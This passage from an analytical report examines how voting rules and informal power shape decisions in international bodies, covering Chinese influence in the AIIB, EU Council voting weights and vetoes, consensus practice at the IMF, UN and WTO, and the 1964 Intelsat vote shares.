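The clearest evidence of Chinese influence is the choice of president. The first president, Jin Liqun, had led the preparations for the bank on Beijing's behalf and served the maximum of two terms. In June 2025 the governors elected Zou Jiayi, a former Chinese vice finance minister (AIIB, 2025). The bank's articles require an open, transparent and merit-based process, but there seems to have been only one contender. The Maldives Ministry of Finance and Planning's *Minister of Finance and Planning Participates in AIIB Governors' Special Session* (2025) describes an interview with "the candidate", followed by the election. The German campaign group Urgewald criticised the choice in *AIIB moves closer to Beijing's center of power* (2026) because of Zou's ties to the Chinese government.

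The president matters more in the AIIB than in most development banks. The AIIB's directors do not live in Beijing and hold regular meetings only four times a year, whereas the World Bank's directors work at its headquarters and sometimes meet twice a week. The AIIB's directors have also delegated the approval of some projects to the president, who recommends others to the board. China cannot block an ordinary loan, but it can block any candidate for president. Ransdell adds that a president is less independent of a member that can protect them from dismissal.

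China's handling of Taiwan's bid to join the bank shows influence that does not depend on votes. Under the bank's articles, an applicant that is not sovereign needs the consent of the member responsible for its international relations, and Beijing claims that responsibility for Taiwan. Taiwan, which is a full member of the Asian Development Bank, abandoned its bid after Beijing required it to use a name that Beijing had approved.

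China's influence over the bank's lending is harder to judge. The board seldom takes formal votes, so the lack of recorded Chinese vetoes is weak evidence either way. Ransdell, writing after only about two years of operations, expected China to influence the choice of projects and contractors indirectly. Co-financing may limit such influence. By January 2026 the bank had financed more than 130 of its roughly 360 projects with other development banks, mainly the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, where the United States and Japan have large votes. Those partners also had to agree to lend.

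### The New Development Bank

China appears to have accepted a more equal arrangement in the New Development Bank, which it founded with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa under an agreement signed in July 2014. Accounts of that bank usually describe equal shares for the five founders and no veto for any of them. Each founder would then have started with 20% of the votes, so China would have needed two partners to pass a decision by simple majority and one to block a decision that required three quarters of the votes.

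China appears to have protected itself much more strongly in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) than in the New Development Bank, which it negotiated in the same period and whose five founders hold equal shares. Equal shares normally require equal contributions, which either limits a bank's capital to what its poorest founder can afford or obliges richer founders to accept fewer votes for their money. They are also easier to agree on among five countries than among the AIIB's 57 founders. According to Ransdell, the New Development Bank had limited membership and was lending slowly by 2018. Its governors were still discussing how to expand the membership in May 2026 (New Development Bank 2026). China may have had less reason to insist on control in the smaller bank, or India and Russia may have refused to join without equal shares.

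## How did large and small states settle their votes in the EU Council?

In the Council of the European Union, national ministers adopt laws together with the European Parliament. No country has ever had enough votes to block a qualified majority alone, not even Germany, which has 145 times Malta's population. Governments bargained over these votes for five decades, first setting a weight for each country and later agreeing on a formula. They kept national vetoes for sensitive subjects such as foreign policy and tax, and for about twenty years they often acted as if they had a veto over everything else too.

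### An unwritten veto

The founding treaty of the European Economic Community provided for qualified majority voting from 1 January 1966. Under the 1958 weights, France's five partners had 13 votes, one more than they needed to outvote it. President Charles de Gaulle feared that they would use this power against the common agricultural policy, the system of farm support that France had worked hard to get. He also opposed plans to give the European Commission and the European Parliament more power over the budget. In July 1965 France stopped attending the Council, beginning the "empty chair" crisis. CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* explains that France resumed negotiations after six months because it feared isolation and harm to its economy.

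The six governments ended the crisis with the Luxembourg compromise. They agreed that if a majority vote would affect a member's "very important interests", they would try for a reasonable time to find a solution that everyone could accept. France added that the talks would then have to continue until all six agreed. The other five insisted on the treaty, which allowed a vote. The six put this disagreement on record and went back to work. The British government later described the compromise as a practical understanding that did not formally modify the treaties (Hansard, 1974).

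The text did not define a vital interest or appoint anyone to judge whether a government really had one at stake. Governments later used the compromise to block decisions on sometimes minor issues, according to CVCE, and unanimity became normal. Contrary to the prediction of Maggi and Morelli's model, the Community kept majority voting in its treaty but largely abandoned it in practice. This began to change in July 1987, when the Single European Act greatly widened the range of decisions the Council could take by qualified majority.

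### Equal votes for France and Germany

The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, gave member states new voting weights ahead of the EU's enlargement into central and eastern Europe. Forethought notes that governments negotiated these weights rather than deriving them from objective criteria. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) calculates their effects in a union of 25 members. It also compares the weights with a draft constitution that would have replaced them with a double majority of more than half of the states and 60% of the population.

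| Country | Share of population | Votes under Nice | Banzhaf index, Nice | Banzhaf index, draft constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.2% | 29 | 8.6% | 13.4% |
| France | 13.1% | 29 | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| United Kingdom | 13.1% | 29 | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| Italy | 12.6% | 29 | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Spain | 9.0% | 27 | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| Poland | 8.4% | 27 | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| Netherlands | 3.6% | 13 | 4.2% | 3.7% |
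| Denmark | 1.2% | 7 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Germany had 38% more people than France but the same number of votes. This parity went back to the Community's beginnings. West Germany's first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told the French official Jean Monnet that he could not conceive of the Community "without total parity". Spain and Poland each had less than half of Germany's population but only two fewer votes.

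By the time the EU had 28 members, they held 352 votes between them. *Protocol (No 36) on Transitional Provisions*, part of the EU treaties, required a Commission proposal to win 260 votes, or 74%, from a majority of the members. Any government could also ask the Council to check that the states in favour had at least 62% of the population. Życzkowski and Słomczyński found that a proposal with enough votes would almost never fail this check. Germany therefore had no more voting power than France, even though the check favoured Germany in principle.

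The draft constitution would have increased Germany's voting power by more than half and cut Poland's by about a sixth. Governments failed to agree on it at a summit in Brussels in December 2003, mainly because of the distribution of votes.

### Poland and the square root

Życzkowski and Słomczyński, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, wanted to replace both systems with one based on the work of Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician. In 1946, Penrose had considered how to distribute votes in the UN General Assembly so that a citizen of a large country would have the same influence as a citizen of a small one. Citizens influence the outcome in two steps, by voting at home for a government that then votes in the international body:

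citizen's influence = chance of deciding the national vote × chance that the country decides the international vote.

If all citizens vote at random, one of them decides the national vote only when the others split evenly. In a country of 101 voters this happens about 8% of the time, and in a country of 401 voters about 4%. Quadrupling the number of voters halves each one's chance, so the chance falls with the square root of the population. To give citizens of every country equal influence, a country's voting power has to rise with that square root. Germany has about 145 times Malta's population, so it should have about 12 times Malta's voting power.

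If states' voting weights are proportional to the square roots of their populations, their voting power is too, but only at a suitable decision threshold. Życzkowski and Słomczyński found that weights and power matched closely for 25 members if a decision needed about 62% of the votes. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) describes the scheme, known as the Jagiellonian Compromise. About 50 scientists endorsed it in an open letter in 2004, and Poland took it to an EU summit in Brussels in 2007 with the slogan "the square root or death". *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), a paper on the voting rules, reports that this had no observable success.

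Penrose's argument is weakest in its assumption that people vote at random. If most citizens of a country want the same thing, their minister speaks for nearly all of them, and the case for votes in proportion to population is stronger. Supporters of the double majority relied on a different idea of equality. *New method of calculating a qualified majority*, a note from the German statistical office (Destatis), links the population count to the principle of "one citizen - one vote".

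National interests probably mattered more than theory. At 2004 populations, square-root weights would have given Germany about 10% of the votes and Poland about 7%. Poland would have had only slightly more power than under the draft constitution, but Germany would have had about 1.5 times Poland's power instead of about twice as much. The other three largest states and the smallest states would also have lost power. Extrapolating from the table above gives Malta about 1.6% of the power under a double majority, because each state counts equally towards one of the two conditions. Square-root weights would have given it about 0.7%. Medium-sized countries such as the Netherlands would have gained from Poland's proposal, but Poland evidently could not build a winning coalition from them.

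### The Lisbon rule

The Treaty of Lisbon, signed in December 2007, adopted the double majority with higher thresholds than in the draft constitution. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* explains the rule, under which the Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation. A proposal from the Commission passes if

- at least 55% of the states vote for it, which means 15 of the present 27, and
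- those states have at least 65% of the EU's population.

If fewer than four states oppose a proposal, it passes even if the states in favour represent less than 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. If the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, it needs 72% of the states, or 20 of 27.

The Council updates the population figures every year. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the shares for 2026, including 18.47% for Germany, 15.18% for France and 13.19% for Italy. If these three states oppose a proposal and the other 24 support it, the proposal passes. The three have 46.84% of the population, far more than the 35% needed to block, but a blocking minority must also include at least four states. If Malta joins them, the proposal fails, even though Malta adds only 0.13%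 of the population.

Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), of the European Parliament's research service, write that the four-state condition is meant to make it harder for large states to block proposals together. As the example shows, large states need only one small ally to meet it. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018), a mathematical study of the rule, finds that the condition has only a marginal effect on voting power.

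The requirement for 15 states protects small countries better. The five largest members have 66% of the population, but they need ten more states to pass anything. The 13 smallest members can block any proposal, although they have less than 10% of the population. Without any of the three largest members, however, it takes at least eight countries to block a proposal by population.

Accounts therefore differ on who gained from the change. An EU delegation's website, europa.ba, said the rule gave smaller nations more weight. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated in *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster* that the 22 smallest members' share of the vote fell from 52% to 30%. The 30% figure covers only the population count and leaves out the count of states, in which each member is equal. Medium-sized countries in central Europe did lose much of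 their ability to block. Under Nice, Poland, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia together had 62% of the votes needed for a blocking minority. They now have 40% of the population needed for one.

A formula also spares governments from negotiating new weights whenever a country joins or leaves. It lets scholars calculate the effects in advance, and *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) does so for the western Balkan candidates and for Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* finds that the seven smallest members lost voting power when the United Kingdom left, even though every remaining country's share of both counts went up.

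### What Poland obtained instead

Poland could not impose the square root, but the treaty needed every member's consent, so Poland could block it by refusing to sign. Schneider found that weaker members have this kind of leverage in major reforms. At Poland's request, governments postponed the double majority until 1 November 2014. Until 31 March 2017, any government could still ask the Council to adopt an act under the Nice weights.

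Several governments tried to invoke the old weights in that period, but the Council never used them, according to Agence Europe's *End of transitional voting system raises questions over imperfections in Lisbon Treaty* (2017). In February 2017, Poland believed it could assemble a blocking minority under the old rule against a reform of the EU's carbon market. The Council's lawyers held that the right to invoke the old rule covered only votes to adopt a law, and that the Council was only setting its position for negotiations with the European Parliament. Their reading fits the protocol's wording, "when an act is to be adopted". But it left the right with little practical value, because governments settle most laws in such negotiations before the formal vote.

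A second concession, which has no end date, lets a minority too small to block a proposal oblige the Council to keep discussing it. EUR-Lex's *Declaration on Article 9 C(4) of the Treaty on European Union* (2007) sets out this decision, which governments attached to the treaty. Until March 2017, the opponents needed at least three quarters of the population, or of the number of states, required for a blocking minority. Since April 2017 they have needed 55% of either, so states with just over 19% of the EU's population are enough. The Council must then do all it can, within a reasonable time, to meet their concerns.

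The delay mechanism became easier to use the day after the right to request the old weights expired. Like the Luxembourg compromise, it provides for more talks, but it is triggered by a numerical threshold rather than a government's claim about its vital interests. The minority cannot use it to block a vote permanently, and any legal deadlines still apply.

### Where one state can still block

The treaties still require unanimity in foreign and security policy and in taxation, which gives each government a veto. A government can use the veto to protect its interests in the matter under discussion, or to get something in return for lifting it. In mid-2025, for example, Slovakia held up a package of sanctions on Russia for several weeks while it sought assurances about the planned end of Russian gas imports.

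Hungary used its veto most persistently during Viktor Orbán's 16 years as prime minister. Early in 2026 he blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that EU leaders had already approved, because of a separate dispute over the Druzhba oil pipeline, according to Mediafax's *Adio, Veto! România și alte 10 state vor o revoluție*. Orbán lost the election on 12 April, and Hungary then withdrew its objection, though the veto rule remained in place. Later that month the EU released the loan and approved further sanctions on Russia, according to Info.sk's *Nemecko žiada koniec práva veta v EÚ* (2026).

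Governments can sometimes avoid a veto by choosing a different legal basis. Until December 2025, they had to renew the freeze on Russian central bank assets unanimously every six months. They then extended it indefinitely under an emergency economic provision that requires only a qualified majority. This works only where the treaties offer another legal basis, and an outvoted state may challenge the choice in court.

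In September 2026, eleven members wrote to the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, to ask for limits on vetoes. Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) names the signatories, which include France, Germany and Spain. As The Insider, a Russian news site, summarises the letter, they want governments to:

- cooperate sincerely and show solidarity;
- abstain more often, so that the others can act without them;
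- stop linking foreign policy decisions to unrelated disputes;
- look into the treaties' existing options for majority voting;
- give substantiated, vital reasons if they oppose a switch to it.

None of this requires a new treaty. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* quotes the signatories' warning that a consensus that prevents action would leave the EU with "legitimacy but no strength". In the autumn, France and Germany also proposed giving up consensus for important foreign policy decisions, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

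The main obstacle is that Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union allows a switch to majority voting in parts of foreign policy only by unanimous agreement. Any member can therefore block the loss of its own veto, as the United States can at the IMF and the permanent five can at the UN. The eleven signatories have 62% of the EU's population, so they would not even form a qualified majority by themselves. No Baltic state signed the letter. Small countries regard the veto as a last resort against larger members, and they may also doubt that a majority would always share their view of Russia.

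Ministers can sometimes reach agreement even when unanimity is required. On 12 October 2026, they approved almost 1,600 new sanctions listings aimed at Russia's arms industry, which Kallas called the largest expansion of the list since the war began (Interfax-Ukraine). Such agreement weakens the immediate case for reform, but the eleven governments fear they will lose their chance for it if the far-right politician Marine Le Pen wins the French presidency in 2027.

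### Why former enemies accepted being outvoted

France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, yet since the late 1980s each has regularly risked being outvoted on laws that bind it. Their common market is probably part of the reason. France gave up its boycott in 1966 because it had too much to lose by staying away, as Maggi and Morelli would expect of a member that values future cooperation. But France still did not accept majority voting, and it returned only with a compromise that it could treat as a veto.

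Money had similarly mixed effects. Farm support gave France a strong reason to stay in the Community, but a majority might vote to take that support away. The EU also spends heavily on its poorer regions, which may help their national governments accept being outvoted on other matters. But Hungary received such money for years and still used its veto, so payments do not reliably restrain a government that can block decisions.

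The EU's courts act as an outside enforcer, which Maggi and Morelli's model lacks. If an outvoted state refuses to apply a law, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. A state that votes for a burdensome measure can therefore be more confident that outvoted states will comply. But a court could not make France take its seat in 1965, and the Court has little jurisdiction over foreign policy. Unanimity has survived there either because governments care more about security or because nobody could enforce a majority decision, and the EU's experience does not show which. Intergovernmentalist scholars favour the first explanation. In E-International Relations' summary, they argue that states cooperate on economic matters but consider security too important to their sovereignty to do the same.

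Similarity between members only partly explains the Council's voting thresholds. Posner and Sykes predict that rich and similar states will accept lower thresholds, which fits the six founders. But the founders soon retreated to unanimity in practice, while a much larger and more varied EU extended majority voting. Each new member added another government that could hold up a decision, which was one reason to extend majority voting.

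The lack of a dominant member may also have helped. Germany, the largest, accepted parity with France for half a century, and even now it has barely half the population needed for a blocking minority. A smaller state that loses a vote has lost to a coalition, and may be on the winning side next time. States that lose too often can also leave. The Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting to new subjects and gave members their first explicit right to withdraw, which the United Kingdom used in 2020. This combination fits Daßler and colleagues' theory that exit rights compensate for lost vetoes.

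## How much do formal votes decide when bodies act by consensus?

The IMF's executive board and the AIIB's directors have detailed voting rules but seldom vote. The UN General Assembly adopts about three quarters of its resolutions without a vote. Payton cites a finding from 2002 that members of the World Trade Organization had never voted. Sceptics conclude that voting rules are a façade and that powerful states get their way by other means. The usual reply is that members know who would win a vote and settle accordingly. Either account would explain why votes are rare, so better evidence comes from what governments pay for votes and what happens when they change or exploit a rule.

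### Informal access for the leader

The fullest sceptical account comes from the political scientist Randall Stone. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, distinguishes three kinds of power:

- Structural power comes from a good outside option, especially one that would hurt other members if the state used it.
- Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and other rights that the rules give a member.
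- Informal power is the ability to get a result by going around normal procedures, for example by lobbying the head of the organisation or influencing its agenda.

A state that could do well by acting alone can't credibly promise to follow a rule that would badly damage its interests. Weaker states can make that promise because they would lose more by breaking it. Stone argues that this makes an exchange possible. Weaker states get more formal power than their resources would justify, and in ordinary times formal power decides what the organisation does. In return, they let the leading state take temporary control when it cares intensely about an issue.

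Members seldom make this exchange explicit, and either side can abandon it. If the leader intervenes too often, weaker members gain too little to stay, and the organisation loses the legitimacy that made it useful to the leader. If intervening is too difficult, the leader may disengage. Founders can make intervention harder or easier through the organisation's design. A court is harder to interfere with than an executive with wide discretion, because judges have to give legal reasons for their rulings.

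The United States has too few votes at the IMF to pass or block a loan alone. Stone's *Controlling Institutions*, which draws on the Fund's archives, interviews and records of loan conditions, argues that a weak executive board and a strong management give the United States an informal channel of influence. His theory predicts that the United States will seek exceptions to the rules only for borrowers that are important to it and urgently need money. Evidence that it also controlled routine lending would count against the theory.

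Stone's theory fits China's position at the IMF less well, because China has neither the leading state's informal access nor the generous share of formal votes that the theory predicts for other members.

### Counting votes without casting them

Payton argues that states bargain "in the shadow of the vote", meaning that each can estimate what would happen if the talks failed. Suppose members with 60% of the IMF's votes favour a proposal and the rest oppose it. If the proposal is a loan, the opponents would lose a vote, so they have a reason to settle for a small change in the terms. If it is a quota increase, which needs 85%, the supporters would lose, so they have to meet the opponents' demands or drop the proposal. Members may avoid a contested vote in both cases, but the voting rule affects what they agree on.

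Consensus therefore differs from unanimity. As Zamora points out, a single dissenter can break a consensus, but this only forces a vote, which the dissenter may lose. If the rules don't provide for a vote, or members are unwilling to hold one, the dissenter has something close to a veto.

Members also consider who has to carry out a decision, because an organisation that depends on governments to act gains little by outvoting the ones it needs most. McIntyre, a scholar quoted by Zamora, wrote in 1954 that states with major interests have influence beyond their votes under any system, and called this "invisible weighting".

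States argue about whether to use voting rules, which they would have no reason to do if the rules did not matter. Payton expects states that would lose a vote to ask for consensus, however powerful they are. At the UN conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s, developing countries, who made up well over two thirds of the participants, wanted majority voting. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community pressed for consensus. The developing countries gave way because a treaty without the major powers would have been worth much less. Under the resulting rules, delegates could vote on a text only after a two-thirds majority had decided that efforts to reach consensus had failed.

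Payton also examined 102 organisations whose founding rules allowed decisions by less than a unanimous vote. Only 18 had written rules for both consensus and a vote, nine with weighted votes and nine with equal votes. Major powers helped found 78% of the 18, compared with 59% of the others, a difference that is not statistically significant at conventional levels. The percentages imply that major powers helped found all nine with weighted votes but only five of the nine with equal votes.

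Founders may therefore have had different reasons for including consensus. It can be a concession to weaker states where votes are weighted, while it protects powerful states from being outvoted by weaker ones where votes are equal. But the sample is small and leaves out bodies, such as the General Assembly, that adopted consensus through practice. Some scholars also doubt that the concession helps weaker states much. Ngaire Woods, whose work Payton discusses, argues that consensus at the IMF and the World Bank reflects the weighted votes and makes decisions less transparent, which would mean that the votes still decide outcomes.

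The EU Council doesn't fully fit either account. Most of its laws pass without any government voting against them, even when a qualified majority would be enough. A study by Kleine, summarised by Stone, finds that ministers depart markedly from the treaties' voting rules but disputes that this serves powerful states. According to Kleine, governments accommodate a member that faces real political trouble at home, while trying to deter unjustified requests for the same treatment. But a government without a blocking minority may also vote yes because it has nothing to gain from losing in public. The high rate of agreement does not show which motive is more common.

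### What a Security Council vote is worth

Temporary members of the UN Security Council offer a better test, because they serve for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the American aid that developing countries received during their terms with what the same countries received in other years between 1946 and 2001. They controlled for regional trends and for changes affecting all countries in the same year. Aid rose by 59% during a term, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

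The timing of the increase is stronger evidence that the United States was paying for votes. Kuziemko and Werker divided the years into three groups by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the quietest years and nearly 170% more in the busiest. Controlling for income per person, which reduces the sample by over a quarter, lowers the increase in the busiest years to about 110%. Aid also returned close to its earlier level after a country left the Council, so a lasting improvement in the country's reputation is unlikely to explain the increase. Development aid from the UN rose by a statistically insignificant 8% on average, but by 53% in the busiest years. This increase seems to have come mainly from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

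Indices of voting power give elected members so little power that their votes should hardly be worth buying, so the indices would not have predicted these payments. But the United States may want more votes than it needs to pass a resolution. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that unanimous resolutions increase American public support for the use of force by six to ten percentage points.

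Dreher and colleagues also studied how members voted, using 36,550 votes on 2,530 drafts from 1946 to 2015. Only 41 drafts failed for lack of a majority, which suggests that sponsors usually checked their support before a vote. The table compares temporary members with countries outside the Council, controlling for fixed differences between countries, common changes over time, income and population.

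| Source of money | Members that always voted with the United States that year | Members that disagreed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| US bilateral aid | +42% | +1% (not significant) |
| IMF loans | +51% | −20% (not significant) |
| World Bank loans | +51% | +16% (not significant) |

The difference between the two groups of members is statistically significant for American aid and IMF loans but not for World Bank loans. The results hold after controlling for how closely a country votes with the United States in the General Assembly. Countries have no IMF programme in most years, so the estimate combines the chance of getting a loan with its size. This makes the percentages less exact than they look. Dreher and colleagues also concede that some omitted factor might affect both votes and money.

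They find that the United States rewarded its allies with bilateral aid, while less friendly countries received more from the IMF and the World Bank. They suggest that American politicians would attack a direct payment to an unfriendly government but can't easily trace a multilateral loan to the administration. Ecuador's president, for example, was critical of the United States when the country served on the Council in 1991–1992. Ecuador supported the American position on 12 resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two others. American aid fell, but IMF commitments rose from $55 million in 1990 to $75 million in 1991. World Bank lending had already jumped from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, the year Ecuador was elected to the Council. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

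This evidence partly supports both accounts. Security Council members can get favours for their votes because the formal rules make those votes count. But a simple majority decides IMF and World Bank loans, so the American vote share alone cannot explain the favours. Dreher and colleagues point to boards that usually act by consensus and to managers who shape their proposals to avoid American opposition.

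Countries on the Council also get easier terms. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, studied up to 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008 and found that Council members had about two and a half fewer policy conditions than the average of eight, though this count does not measure their severity. *Global horse trading*, a study of 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, finds that temporary members were also more likely to take part in IMF programmes.

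Studies of general alignment with the United States are harder to interpret, because friendly governments may differ from others in their policies and needs. Thacker's *The High Politics of IMF Lending* found that aligning more closely with the United States raised a developing country's chance of an IMF loan between 1985 and 1994, while its existing alignment had no significant effect. Chen and Zhang's *How Does the US Affect the Lending Decision Preferences* (2025) did find that existing alignment mattered, as did economic and military ties. Critics object that the evidence for American dominance depends heavily on using General Assembly votes to measure alignment.

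Seats on an organisation's board also seem to bring benefits, even if the board rarely votes. Luongo's *Small States at the IMF* cites studies that find such benefits at the IMF, the World Bank and the European Investment Bank, but warns that countries may win seats because they are already influential. According to Stone, Morrison found that the World Bank favoured developing countries on its board less after reforms. The United States and other donors had used informal influence to bring about those reforms.

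### How Congress tried to buy weighted votes

The UN General Assembly approves the budget by a two-thirds majority with one vote per state, so members that pay little can outvote those that pay most of it. In 1985 the US Congress tried to change this rule with the Kassebaum Amendment. According to O'Neill and Peleg, the United States would cut its contribution by a fifth unless the UN adopted weighted voting on budgetary matters.

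The United States did not get weighted votes, which would have reduced most members' power. Instead, the Assembly agreed in December 1986 that a committee would seek consensus on the outline of the budget. Consensus gave the United States more leverage over spending without changing any member's vote, and the Assembly could still vote if the talks failed. This fits Payton's expectation that powerful states will ask for consensus when they are in the minority. But the compromise did not end the conflict over the budget. In 2000, O'Neill and Peleg wrote that the conflict had steadily expanded and harmed the UN's effectiveness.

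The dispute is evidence that formal votes matter, since Congress is unlikely to have risked a quarrel over votes that made no difference. It also shows their limits, because the majority could approve a budget but could not make the United States pay its share.

### The WTO's court of appeal

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, members adopted a dispute panel's report only by consensus, so the losing state could veto it. When they founded the WTO in 1995, they removed this veto by reversing the consensus rule. A report now passes unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

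Members kept the ordinary form of consensus for appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals against these reports. Under the WTO's founding agreement, consensus exists if no member present formally objects. The United States complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its authority, and refused to agree to new appointments. By December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three members it needed to hear an appeal. Members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can now block a report by appealing to a body that cannot sit. The United States used its formal right to block appointments, and this in effect restored the veto over reports that the founders had abolished.

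The other members did not outvote the United States, although the WTO's general rules allow a vote, with one vote per state, when consensus fails. The rules on disputes require consensus, so a vote would have been legally doubtful. Even a lawful vote might have achieved little if the United States had then ignored the court. The largest traders faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when a group of developing countries and middle powers blocked the start of the Uruguay Round of trade talks. The United States, the European Community and Japan renegotiated the agenda instead of calling a vote, which Payton thinks they would probably have lost.

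Stone's theory helps explain why the United States went so far. A court gives a leading state little informal access, and a leading state that finds it too hard to interfere may disengage. The founders had kept losing states from blocking rulings, but the court still depended on every member's consent.

### When the formal rule binds

A voting rule matters most when an organisation needs a recorded decision to act and a member that cares about the outcome has enough votes to block that decision. The IMF's managers can soften the terms of a loan in private, but they can't increase quotas without 85% of the votes. Private lobbying can win votes for a Security Council resolution, but the resolution still needs those votes to pass, which is why a threatened veto has force.

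Voting rules matter less when staff have wide discretion, or when a leading state can pursue the same aim elsewhere. Stone expects more informal influence where power is concentrated in one state and that state's interests change unpredictably. The EU, for example, is more informal in security policy than in trade. He also expects formal rules to matter more as American power declines, because the United States will have to show more restraint to keep institutions legitimate. The dispute over the Appellate Body suggests that a leading state in decline can instead use its formal rights to obstruct.

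Weaker states that want their votes to count therefore also need to bargain over who drafts proposals, who appoints staff and judges, and what happens if members fail to agree. At the WTO, the American refusal to approve new judges would have been much less effective if sitting judges had stayed in office until members agreed on successors.

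## How did the United States trade future votes for speed in Intelsat?

Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States took 61% of the votes in the organisation but promised to negotiate new rules within a few years, when it expected to have less bargaining power. Those rules took effect in 1973 and capped its share of the votes at 40%. Intelsat is therefore a test of whether a leader that can act alone gives up votes only for something it cannot easily get by itself.

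### Why a near-monopolist wanted partners

President Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite system in May 1961, the month after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first man in space. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 provided for COMSAT, a private American company mandated to build the system with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), other countries had put no substantial pressure on the United States to share.

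The United States had both the technology and the money. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares, which equaled the 1964 agreement's estimate of the whole system's cost. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for talks in Rome in February 1964, predicted that Europe would need many years to launch a competing system. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American negotiators, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that some senators had wanted to keep the technology in American hands and lease circuits to other countries.

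Forethought describes several reasons for choosing partners instead:

- The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It wanted to win support in developing countries with a shared system, and a system it had imposed on them would have undermined that aim.
- A satellite is useless without ground stations, which foreign governments had to build or permit.
- Satellites also needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by one vote per country.
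- The telephone company AT&T was planning a system of its own. Officials expected it to serve mainly the busy routes between the United States and Europe, with satellites that needed more expensive ground stations.

### Avoiding the UN and facing Europe

Within a month of the 1962 Act, the American government had decided to keep the negotiations out of the UN. It feared that the Soviet Union would delay them there, and that developing countries would insist on equal votes. It preferred to settle terms first with a small group of allies, especially the Europeans, who had cable and radio networks to protect.

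European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind. They could still improve their position by refusing to bargain separately. When the Americans proposed a series of bilateral talks in March 1964, Ambassador Ortona replied for the 22 governments of the European Conference on Satellite Communications that they were "determined to negotiate in common", according to State Department records. COMSAT disliked dealing with the group, but the United States agreed to send a delegation in April and insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the negotiations as a counterweight.

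Besides votes, membership gave the Europeans ownership of the satellites in proportion to their contributions, and the right to use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties. Their companies could expect contracts in rough proportion to their country's contribution, but only if their bids matched the best on quality, price and delivery.

### The votes of 1964

Each member of Intelsat had a quota, a percentage that determined its votes, its contribution and its share of ownership. The founders set quotas by each member's expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States was the largest user, and it could also count long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

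The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists the American quota as 61.0%. The agreement let newcomers take at most 17% in total and reduced every founder's quota in proportion to make room, so founders kept at least 83% of their original votes. The United States was therefore guaranteed at least 50.6%, provided that it paid its part of any additional costs. Forethought gives the quota as 60.1% and the minimum as 50.5%, but these figures cannot both be right, because a quota of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, just short of a majority.

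| Members | Votes at the start | Votes if newcomers took their full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| Fifteen European founders | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0% |

The governing committee had to try to reach unanimity, and usually did. If it failed, a simple majority of the votes cast could decide routine matters, so the United States, which started with 61% of the votes, could carry them alone. On fourteen important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points, which meant 73.5% of the votes at the start. The United States could therefore block any of these decisions but needed other members' support to pass one.

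The United States also could not pass a decision with only Canada, Australia and Japan, whose combined 8.5% left it four points short. It needed the votes of at least one large European country or several small ones. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each, so any of the three could fill the gap. The Europeans could block a decision if they stayed together, but not if one of these three sided with the United States and its other partners, so they had the same reason to vote as a bloc that they had for negotiating as one.

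On four of the fourteen matters, the United States had a way around a European block. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. The lower margin applied to:

- the type of satellite for basic global coverage;
- budgets, contracts and launches for that coverage and for the first experimental satellites.

Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5% of the votes, presumably by design. With all three, the United States could override a united Europe and get the first global system built. If any of them refused, even Japan with its 2%, the United States again needed a European vote. The lower margin therefore weakened Europe and gave each of these three countries more influence.

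A committee meeting also needed the largest member plus others holding 8.5% of the votes, so the Europeans could not stop the committee's work by staying away, as France tried to do in the European Economic Community a year later. The other ten important matters, including charges, standards for ground stations, the terms for newcomers and COMSAT's pay, always needed the full 12.5 points.

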